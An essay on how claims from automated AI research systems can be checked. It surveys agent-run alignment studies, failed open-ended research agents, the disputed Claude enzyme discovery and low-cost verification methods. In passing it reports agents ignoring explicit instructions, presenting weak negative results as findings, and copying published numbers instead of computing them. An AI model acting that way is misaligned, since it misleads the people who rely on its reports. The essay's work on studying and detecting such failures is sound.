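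The agents also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed any. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value.

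In an early trial on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the released model. The main experiment also tested models in this kind of multi-turn conversation, but here Sonnet was optimising for the score, so the result is weaker evidence of general improvement.

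### Questions from unpublished papers

Both Anthropic studies gave the agents a score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can answer a research question when nobody has defined a score in advance. They took the questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't have looked up the answers or learned them in training. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this design a shadow evaluation.

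One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and access to processors for experiments.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the other got a 1. The agent working on tables of data had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The likelihood ratio is close to 1, because a few small tests are nearly as likely to fail if a useful signal exists as if none does.

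Kirgis and colleagues describe five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what would count as an adequate answer, and presented weak negative results as real findings.
- They used less than half of their budget for calls to the model, although they could see how much was left.
- When AI reviewers criticised the design of an experiment, they mostly added caveats instead of changing it.
- They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.
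- They ignored explicit instructions, including the limit on the paper's length.

The persona agent's log shows why the choice of test matters. The agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but stopped exploring after five hours because the first method looked promising. It later repeated a negative finding on several sizes of one model and on a model from another company. After an AI reviewer rejected the draft, the agent tested a rival way of steering the model's behaviour, using the same training budget. That comparison overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent could have found this out much earlier.

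The agents did better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault without help. This was more surprising than the rejections, given what eleven collaborators had predicted in a survey beforehand. Nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and the median estimate of the agents' chance of producing a paper worth at least a weak acceptance was only 30%.

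Poor software connecting the model to its tools could also explain the low grades. Kirgis and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so a fault specific to the first model or its software is a less likely explanation.

Another explanation is that the graders were biased. They knew an AI system had written the papers, they were co-authors of the evaluation, and they may have preferred their own approach after months of work on it. The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But one external reviewing tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents' self-reviews never accepted a draft, so nobody knows whether those self-reviews can recognise a good paper. A stronger control would have experts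 grade a mix of the agents' papers and human papers on similar questions, without knowing which are which.

Ordinary peer review would provide such blinding, but its decisions can be inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that NeurIPS would reject about half of the papers it accepts if it ran the process again. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of getting in, a developer who submits twenty will get at least one acceptance about 88% of the time.

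The study covers only two questions, so it can't show how often agents would fail at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

### An enzyme system found twice

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. They asked the agents to search DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

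About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20 (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*). One agent found a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for an enzyme. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for gene editing. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic said that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and an accompanying protein as parts of a system (The Indian Express, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*).

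Anthropic's scientists then showed in laboratory experiments that cells copy the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. These experiments had a different starting point from the database search, and their result makes it less likely that the repeats are an error in the recorded sequences or an inactive stretch of DNA. They don't show what the system does, and Anthropic says its function is unknown.

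Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had studied it for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Mestre had not published the work. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says Claude had access to his draft thesis, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He also disputes the comparison with CRISPR and says the system is a type of retron, which makes DNA from an RNA template.

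Mestre has suggested two explanations for the overlap. His material may somehow have reached the model through training, or, as he considers more likely, the search may have depended on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies. He told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had (Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

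According to The Irish Times, Anthropic says that it did not train the model on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* also reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's unpublished work. If Anthropic's account is correct, the training explanation is wrong, but it would still be unclear how much its scientists' expertise shaped the search.

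On 16 October, Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) reported further comments from Mestre, who said that the two groups had found the same genes in the same viruses. He also argued that Claude was working within an area that people had chosen, because it had received a narrow biological problem and data that experts had already processed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic has said that its researchers contributed only the initial instructions and the laboratory work.

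### When are two discoveries independent?

Whether the two discoveries are independent matters more for some claims than for others. Anyone can look for the repeats in the public sequences, so their existence doesn't depend on how Claude noticed them. If both groups relied on the same sequences, their agreement does little to rule out errors in those sequences, and the laboratory experiment is better evidence on that point. But if the claim is that Claude can find unknown biological systems with little help, a leak or close human guidance would be a serious rival explanation.

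The match is what we would expect if information had leaked, but it may not be very surprising without a leak. If the agents had picked their 20 candidates at random from 3,500, any given candidate would have had only a 0.6% chance of being included. But they were looking for oddities, and a long series of regular repeats might catch anyone's attention. Many groups also have unpublished work on these enzymes, so a new finding could easily overlap with somebody's. Without knowing how conspicuous the pattern is, we can't calculate a useful likelihood ratio from the match.

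A better test would repeat the search many times with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared anything with Claude. If that model found the system about as often, a leak would not be needed to explain the original result. Researchers could also take the model used in the original search, give it no access to Mestre's files, and ask it about unpublished laboratory details that nobody could infer from the DNA. Correct answers would be strong evidence of a leak, but wrong ones would be weaker evidence against it, because a model can fail to recall something it learned in training.

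Neither test would show how much human direction contributed. To test this, people who don't know about the system could write several equally broad instructions and run the search on less processed data. If the agents still made the same finding, expert guidance would be a much less plausible explanation for their success. News reports up to 16 October mention no tests of this kind.

### What changed in each test

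The four cases changed different parts of the original work, so they weakened different rivals.

| Claim or result | What changed | Rival made less likely | Main rival left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak-to-strong method with a PGR of 0.97 | The dataset | The method fits only the chat data | It depends on the two small models |
| Training methods for ten alignment failures | The benchmark, the format and the size of the model | The methods fit only the original tests | The evaluators and Claude models share a blind spot |
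| The low grades for agents' research papers | The model and its software, for one paper | One system was unusually poor | The graders preferred their own approach |
| A new enzyme system | Laboratory measurement in place of a database search | The repeats are inactive or a sequencing error | For Claude's independence, human guidance or leaked information |

The production trial is missing from the table because its null result didn't clearly rule out any rival explanation. The trial changed the model, the data and the training system together, so the null result could have come from any of them. Changing one at a time would have made the result easier to interpret.

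The improvements in the August study held up under more changes than those in the April study. This may be because the August agents had to improve results on several benchmarks at once, as Wen and colleagues had recommended. The failure of the method developed on a single benchmark supports that explanation. But the two studies set different problems, and the August methods were not tested in Anthropic's full production system. Improvements in reducing flattery in a small model may simply transfer more easily than improvements in learning from a poor teacher.

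The results from Anthropic and from Kirgis and colleagues look contradictory, and bias could explain part of the difference. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its agents succeed, while graders who have spent months on a question may be hard on someone else's answer. The choice of tasks probably matters more. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, and Kirgis and colleagues deliberately chose questions without one.

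Both groups found that agents can run long series of machine-learning experiments with little help. Because the groups' likely biases run in opposite directions, their agreement is stronger evidence than another favourable study from either one would be.

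## How can a claim from an automated research system be checked at reasonable cost?

Most of the outside tests described above needed expert graders, a laboratory or a company's own training system. Few people who read a new claim have access to any of these, and automated research systems can produce claims far faster than anyone can test them this thoroughly. Checkers can still learn a lot from tests that need few resources if they choose ones for which the likely explanations predict different results. Several groups have also published procedures that use AI agents for much of the work, though no single procedure rules out every rival explanation.

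### A three-point gain

Suppose a system reports that its new training method raises a language model's score on a public test by three points. The method may work, but there are four obvious rival explanations:

- **Extra tuning.** The system tried many settings for the new method and only a few for the old one.
- **Lucky seeds.** A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, so the same method scores slightly differently each time.
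- **Leaked test data.** Some of the test questions got into the new method's training data.
- **A coding error.** A bug in the new method's code inflates its score.

The table shows what should happen to the three-point gain in five tests, assuming that any leak or bug lies outside the component credited with the gain.

| Test | Method works | Extra tuning | Lucky seeds | Leaked data | Coding error |
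|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tune the old method equally | Stays | Goes | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Retrain both with fresh seeds | Stays | Stays | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| Score both on a sealed new test set | Stays | Stays | Uncertain | Goes | Stays |
| Retrain without the claimed component | Goes | Stays | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| Have another model family re-implement it from the written description, on another base model | Usually stays | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes |

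Luck can be a serious rival explanation for a gain. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each method is run once, a new method that is no better than the old one will still beat it by three points or more about 8% of the time. A system that tries 20 such methods, each against its own baseline run, has an 81% chance of seeing at least one gain that large.

To rank the tests, suppose there is a 30% chance that the method works, a 25% chance each that the gain came from tuning or from luck, and a 10% chance each that it came from a leak or from a coding error. "Stays" means a 90% chance that the gain survives, "usually stays" 60%, "uncertain" 50% and "goes" 5%. A training run costs $100. These figures are hypothetical, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

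| Test | Work needed | Cost | Expected information gain | Bits per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the component | 5 training runs | $500 | 0.62 bits | 1.24 |
| Fresh seeds | 10 training runs | $1,000 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 |
| Equal tuning | 30 training runs | $3,000 | 0.47 bits | 0.16 |
| Sealed test set | 2,000 new questions | $2,000 | 0.28 bits | 0.14 |
| Re-implementation | 50 training runs and an agent's time | $6,000 | 0.26 bits | 0.04 |

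The sealed test needs this many questions because three points is a small difference. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the questions, the standard error of the measured gap would be about 1.9 points with 400 questions and 0.9 points with 2,000.

The checkers remove the component first because this test is cheap and addresses three rival explanations at once. If the gain remains without the component, the probability that the method works drops from 30% to about 3%, and the checkers can stop after spending $500. If the gain disappears, that probability rises to 50%, and luck becomes the main rival explanation at 42%, so running the experiment with fresh seeds is the obvious next test. If the gain persists with new seeds, the probability that the method works rises to 83%.

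The removal test can mislead because the system chose its settings with the component in place. Those settings may suit the model badly once the component is removed, so the gain could disappear even if extra tuning, rather than the component, had caused it. Tuning the old method just as much would reveal this.

If the first four tests all favour the method, its probability reaches 94%. But all four reuse the original code. If a bug in the component itself produces the gain, removing the component removes the gain, just as it would if the method worked. If this kind of bug is considered, the method's probability after all four tests is 73%, and the bug's is 24%. A successful re-implementation would raise the method's probability to 97%.

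Re-implementation is a poor first test because it is expensive and a failure is hard to interpret. It may fail only because the written description left something out or the method doesn't suit the other base model. After the two cheapest tests, a failed re-implementation would lower the claim's probability only from 83% to 67%.

Some checks take almost no effort, such as reading the logs to see how many settings the system tried for each method, and searching the training data for the test questions. If the system gathered its own training data from the web, a leak is more likely than assumed here, and checkers should run the sealed test earlier.

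### Writing the analysis again from the paper

In agentic reproduction, AI agents try to re-derive a published result. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the original data and a description of the methods for 48 papers in economics and political science, but not the papers, their results or their code. The researchers hid the results because, in early versions, agents that could see the published numbers often copied them. The agents wrote the analysis from scratch and filled in tables with the numbers blanked out. The researchers also checked the agents' logs for forbidden files and for numbers typed in without a calculation.

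In the best of seven set-ups, which used GPT-5.4, the agents' coefficients had the same sign as the published ones 91% of the time. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. More than 80% of the agents' coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the published values. These figures leave out the 14% of coefficients that the agents failed to produce.

Human checkers had already confirmed that the original code for all 48 papers produced the published numbers. The study is therefore a kind of positive control for agentic reproduction, and it shows that mismatches are common even when the published numbers do follow from the code. Suppose that reproduction fails to match 20% of sound numbers and 90% of numbers produced by a coding error. A mismatch then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of an error. If 5% of published numbers contain errors, a match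 lowers the probability of an error in that number to less than 1%, while a mismatch raises it only to 19%, so a mismatch is mainly a reason to look at the code.

Rerunning the same agent is a limited check. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the task on 20 papers with two of the set-ups, between 25% and 32% of the coefficients moved by more than 1.96 original standard errors between runs. Repeated runs can average out that noise, but they can't supply information the paper leaves out. For example, one paper didn't explain how its data coded political parties, and an agent assumed that 100 meant the Democrats when the correct code was 200.

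Kohler and colleagues used another AI agent to trace the causes of mismatches, and it most often attributed them to incomplete descriptions in the papers. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the persistent mismatches it examined. The tracing is fairly unreliable, though. Human auditors agreed that 49 of 53 flagged differences were meaningful, but they confirmed the stated cause for only 33 of those 49 and were unsure about another 10.

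Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, used an AI agent to try to reproduce 20 papers based on an American cancer registry. They split the papers' findings into 2,190 claims, and the agent reproduced 77.4% of them. A numerical claim counted as reproduced if the agent's result was within 5% of the published value. The agent could read the published results, so it had more opportunity than the agents in the other study to adjust its analysis until the numbers matched.

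The agent failed to reproduce 420 claims. Liu and colleagues attributed 251 of these failures to problems with the data, mostly records they could no longer obtain, and only 48 to mistakes by the agent. A failed reproduction in this study is therefore very weak evidence that the original paper was wrong.

An agent that rewrote the analysis behind the three-point gain from its description would probably not repeat a coding error in the original. If it reused the same training data, though, any leak in that data would still affect the result.

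### Replacing the code a piece at a time

A checker can rewrite part of the original code, rather than running it unchanged or rewriting all of it. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) built the AutoExperiment benchmark from four machine-learning papers. They deleted between one and five functions (self-contained blocks of code) from the original program and asked an agent to rewrite them using the paper, run the experiment and report the results. An attempt passed if every result came within 5% of the original.

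With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the time. With two missing, it passed 9.6% of the time, and with five missing, most models' pass rates were close to zero. The drop from one to two is only a little steeper than we would expect if success on each function were independent, which would give 13.3% (36.5% of 36.5%). These models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the scores.

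Kim and colleagues designed the benchmark to test agents, so it treats the original code as correct. A checker could use the same technique to test the code itself, by rewriting some of its functions. If one of 23 functions has a bug, rewriting five at random has a 22% chance of replacing the faulty one, and choosing the functions that most affect the result should work better. If the new version gives a different answer, the checker only has to compare the rewritten functions with the originals.

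A rewritten function is only partly a new starting point, because the agent can see the code around it. Kim and colleagues found that agents could often fill in a single missing function without reading the paper, but relied on the paper more as more of the code was removed. An agent that infers a function from the surrounding code may reproduce the original programmer's assumptions.

Newer agents work from the paper alone. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, hid a results figure in each of 310 tasks and gave agents an hour and part of one processor to recreate it. On papers from scientific fields outside its training, their agent Faraday outscored Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks. The developers were reporting on their own system, and another AI model did the scoring, although human experts' rankings broadly agreed. Many of the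 experiments were too big to run in an hour, so the agents ran smaller versions, which might fail because of their size rather than a fault in the paper.

### Adding up falsification tests

In 2025, Kexin Huang, Ying Jin and colleagues introduced POPPER, a system whose AI agents work out something that existing data should show if a hypothesis is true, then test for it. The agents keep devising and running new tests until the evidence is strong enough or they reach a limit. To check a claim that a gene helps control an immune signal, for example, they might test whether the gene is unusually active in the relevant cells.

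Testing repeatedly creates a problem, because an agent that runs five tests of a false hypothesis and accepts any p-value below 0.05 has a 23% chance of at least one false success. POPPER deals with this by using e-values. An e-value is a number, never negative, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis (that there is nothing to find) is true:

$$\mathbb{E}[e\mid \text{null}]\le 1.$$

An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet doesn't make money on average, so a large payout is evidence that the hypothesis is false. A likelihood ratio with the null hypothesis in the denominator is one kind of e-value. A standard way to turn a p-value into an e-value is $e=1/(2\sqrt{p})$.

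Someone who puts the whole payout from each bet on the next one ends up with the product of the e-values. If all the null hypotheses are true, the chance that this product ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however many tests there are:

$$P\Bigl(\max_t \prod_{i=1}^{t} e_i \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\Bigr)\le \alpha.$$

Suppose the agents accept a 10% risk of a false success, so the product of the e-values has to reach 10. Three tests give p-values of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.01, which become e-values of 3.5, 0.9 and 5.0. The product is 3.2 after two tests and 16 after three, so the agents can stop there. The weak second test lowers the product from 3.5 to 3.2, but they can't leave it out.

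Checking takes less work when checkers can stop as soon as they have enough evidence. For the three-point gain, they could add fresh seeds a few at a time instead of doing ten runs at the start. Huang and colleagues reported that POPPER validated biological hypotheses about as well as human scientists in roughly a tenth of the time.

The guarantee requires each bet to be fair given everything the agents have already seen, which may fail if they reuse the same data. It also assumes that the predicted pattern would be absent if the hypothesis were false. Suppose the agents test whether low vitamin D causes depression by looking for five associations in UK Biobank. If poor health produces all five, the product will grow quickly and the agents will accept a false causal claim, even though the associations are real and the statistics are correct. POPPER uses a language model to judge whether each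 test is relevant, but the main rival explanation can predict the same result on a relevant test. And because POPPER works with existing data, it can't run the vitamin D supplement trial that would separate the two explanations.

### Where a score came from

An agent might run dozens of experiments and report a high score that it could have reached without them, using public information and what it already knew. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a Discovery Certification Protocol to test for this. It has three stages, which they call gates:

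1. Evaluators score the result on sealed data and confirm that it beats a baseline by a margin set in advance.
2. Fresh agents try to reach nearly the same score by any valid method. They have the same model, tools, budget, starting information and web pages as the original agent, but not its experimental history or any new measurements. If a single one succeeds, the claim fails.
3. Pairs of agents continue from the same saved point. One receives the true results of its experiments and the other receives uninformative messages. The true results have to improve the outcome by a set margin. This gate is optional.

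Ning and colleagues tried the protocol on two public datasets, one about the resistance of yacht hulls and one about radar signals. In each, an agent had to estimate how well 16 versions of an analysis would perform. It knew two of the answers and could measure eight more. At the second gate, none of 96 fresh agents reached the original agent's score on either dataset. With no successes in 96 independent attempts, the upper limit on the success rate, at 99% confidence, is

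$$1-0.01^{1/96}\approx 0.0468.$$

If fresh agents succeeded more than 4.68% of the time, 96 failures in a row would have had less than a 1% chance.

This doesn't show that reaching the score without the experiments is impossible. If each attempt by a fresh agent had a 1% chance of success, all 96 would still fail 38% of the time. The researchers also ran 45 positive controls for each dataset, and all of them succeeded, but these agents only had to copy a marker from a file. The controls therefore showed that the agents could read and write files, but didn't test whether they were good at the task.

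At the third gate, agents that received true measurements reached the target in 9 of 30 attempts on the yacht data and 16 of 30 on the radar data, while agents that received uninformative messages never did. But neither dataset met all the conditions set in advance, so the formal result was inconclusive. Two simulated tasks passed all three gates. Ning and colleagues ran all of these audits themselves and issued no formal certificates.

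A pass is evidence that the score depended on what the agent learned from its experiments, but not evidence about why the new method scores higher. If the three-point gain came entirely from extra tuning, it would still hold up on sealed data, fresh agents without the tuning results would fall short, and true feedback would beat uninformative messages. A method that really worked would give the same three results, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1. A failure at the second gate doesn't count against the method either, because a method can be good even if any capable agent could have found it without experiments.

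### How well people and AI systems find errors

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI checkers in a randomised experiment called the AI Replication Games. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study with the original code, look for coding errors, and propose two further checks. Some teams worked without AI, and some used ChatGPT as they liked. In the AI-led teams, people gave the material to ChatGPT and followed its guidance without reading the paper or code.

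| | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors. Because the teams were assigned at random, a difference in skill is an unlikely explanation. The AI-assisted teams may have relied too much on ChatGPT, or spent time on prompts instead of reading the code, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

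The 37% figure is out of date. The AI-led teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the agents in the 2026 studies succeeded at the harder task of writing the analysis themselves. It is less clear how much better AI systems have become at finding errors, because neither Kohler and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues planted known errors to test whether their agents would notice them. Anyone who relies on an AI checker could run this test with fairly little effort. If the checker finds only 3 of 20 planted errors, a report of no errors from it is very weak evidence that the work is correct.

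False alarms are the other concern. Brodeur and colleagues found no sign that teams using AI reported more false errors than the others, but the AI-led teams reported so few errors of any kind that they had little opportunity to. In the cancer-registry study, however, Liu and colleagues had AI systems vary the analytical choices behind 579 fully reproduced findings, much like the multiverse analyses described earlier. The systems flagged 55 findings where a choice might seriously change a conclusion. A medical expert on the team examined ten of the flagged cases and found that nine didn't hold up and one needs further work.

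In one false alarm, an AI system changed the definition of bone cancer, which added 3,974 records and made survival appear to improve significantly. An expert judged that the new records came from a different group of patients and that the original definition was better.

Of the 55 findings, 41 were each flagged by only one of the six AI analysts. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that different systems notice different problems. But the same pattern would appear if most flags were false alarms and each system made different ones. Expert review of the 14 findings that at least two analysts flagged would help decide between these explanations, because real problems should be more common among them if systems rarely share false alarms. Ten cases are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms precisely. Even if the tenth is a real problem, the true share of real problems could be anywhere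 from almost zero to about 45%.

### When checking costs more than the claim

One objection is that checking costs too much to keep up with new claims. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce a study in ten leading economics journals. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, an AI agent produced a complete analysis for $1.68. If a careful check costs 200 times as much as a new claim, most claims will go unchecked.

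That is true if people check every claim in full, but they don't have to. Re-implementing 100 claims like the three-point gain would cost $600,000. About 21 or 22 would pass, and 84% of those would be real. Checkers could instead remove the component from every method, then run fresh seeds only where the gain disappeared. This would cost about $107,000. About 31 claims would pass, and 83% of those would be real. Together, the two tests are nearly as reliable as re-implementation, cost less than a fifth as much, and keep more of the good methods.

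The cheap tests are less reliable if the systems tend to make errors in the components themselves. If every coding error were of that kind, only 67% of the claims that passed would be real. Checkers could estimate how common these errors are by re-implementing a random sample of the claims that passed, which would also give readers an idea of how far to trust the rest.

AI agents lower the cost of checking claims as well as making them. Ning and colleagues spent $61 on the 504 sessions for one of their three-gate audits and $54 on the 419 sessions for another. Anyone can then recalculate the decision from the saved records without paying for the sessions again. Kim and colleagues capped each attempt at $1 of model use. These figures exclude the work of designing the tasks and sealing the data, and the expert time needed to sort real problems from false alarms. If nine flags in ten are false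 and an expert needs three hours to check each flag, finding one real problem takes 30 hours on average.

How much agents save also depends on which model does the checking. A copy of the model that made the claim may miss the same errors, so a cheap check by that copy may provide little evidence. A model from another company is a better choice, although models from different companies still share many errors.

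How much to spend on checking a claim depends on what people will do with the result. If nobody is going to use the new training method, even $500 may be too much. If a company is about to spend millions of dollars training a model with it, $6,000 for a re-implementation is a small expense.

### Checks that need new physical experiments

The procedures above mostly run on computers. Computers are enough to check many claims about software, since checkers can train another model or write new test questions. Anthropic, for example, needed no laboratory to test its agents' methods on new datasets and larger models.

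To rule out a rival explanation that affects the data, a check on a claim about the physical world must use data that the rival didn't affect. If hospitals had recorded tumour sites wrongly, an agent could still reproduce every claim in the cancer-registry papers exactly. Finding the mistake would take separate medical records or a new examination of tissue samples. In one simulated task in the study by Ning and colleagues, the agent found the best recipe for a catalyst, but a chemist would still have to make a real catalyst to learn whether the simulation was right.

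Suitable data may already exist, like the genetic data from outside UK Biobank that Mulugeta and colleagues used. Physical experiments are hardest to avoid when the claim is about something nobody has measured, such as what the new enzyme system does in a cell, or when the rival explanation is a common cause that only an intervention can rule out.

Running the computer checks first usually makes sense, because a $500 test may save a laboratory from working for months on a result caused by a coding error. But if the leading rival explanation is a faulty instrument or a contaminated sample, checkers should start with a new measurement, even if it is the most expensive test.
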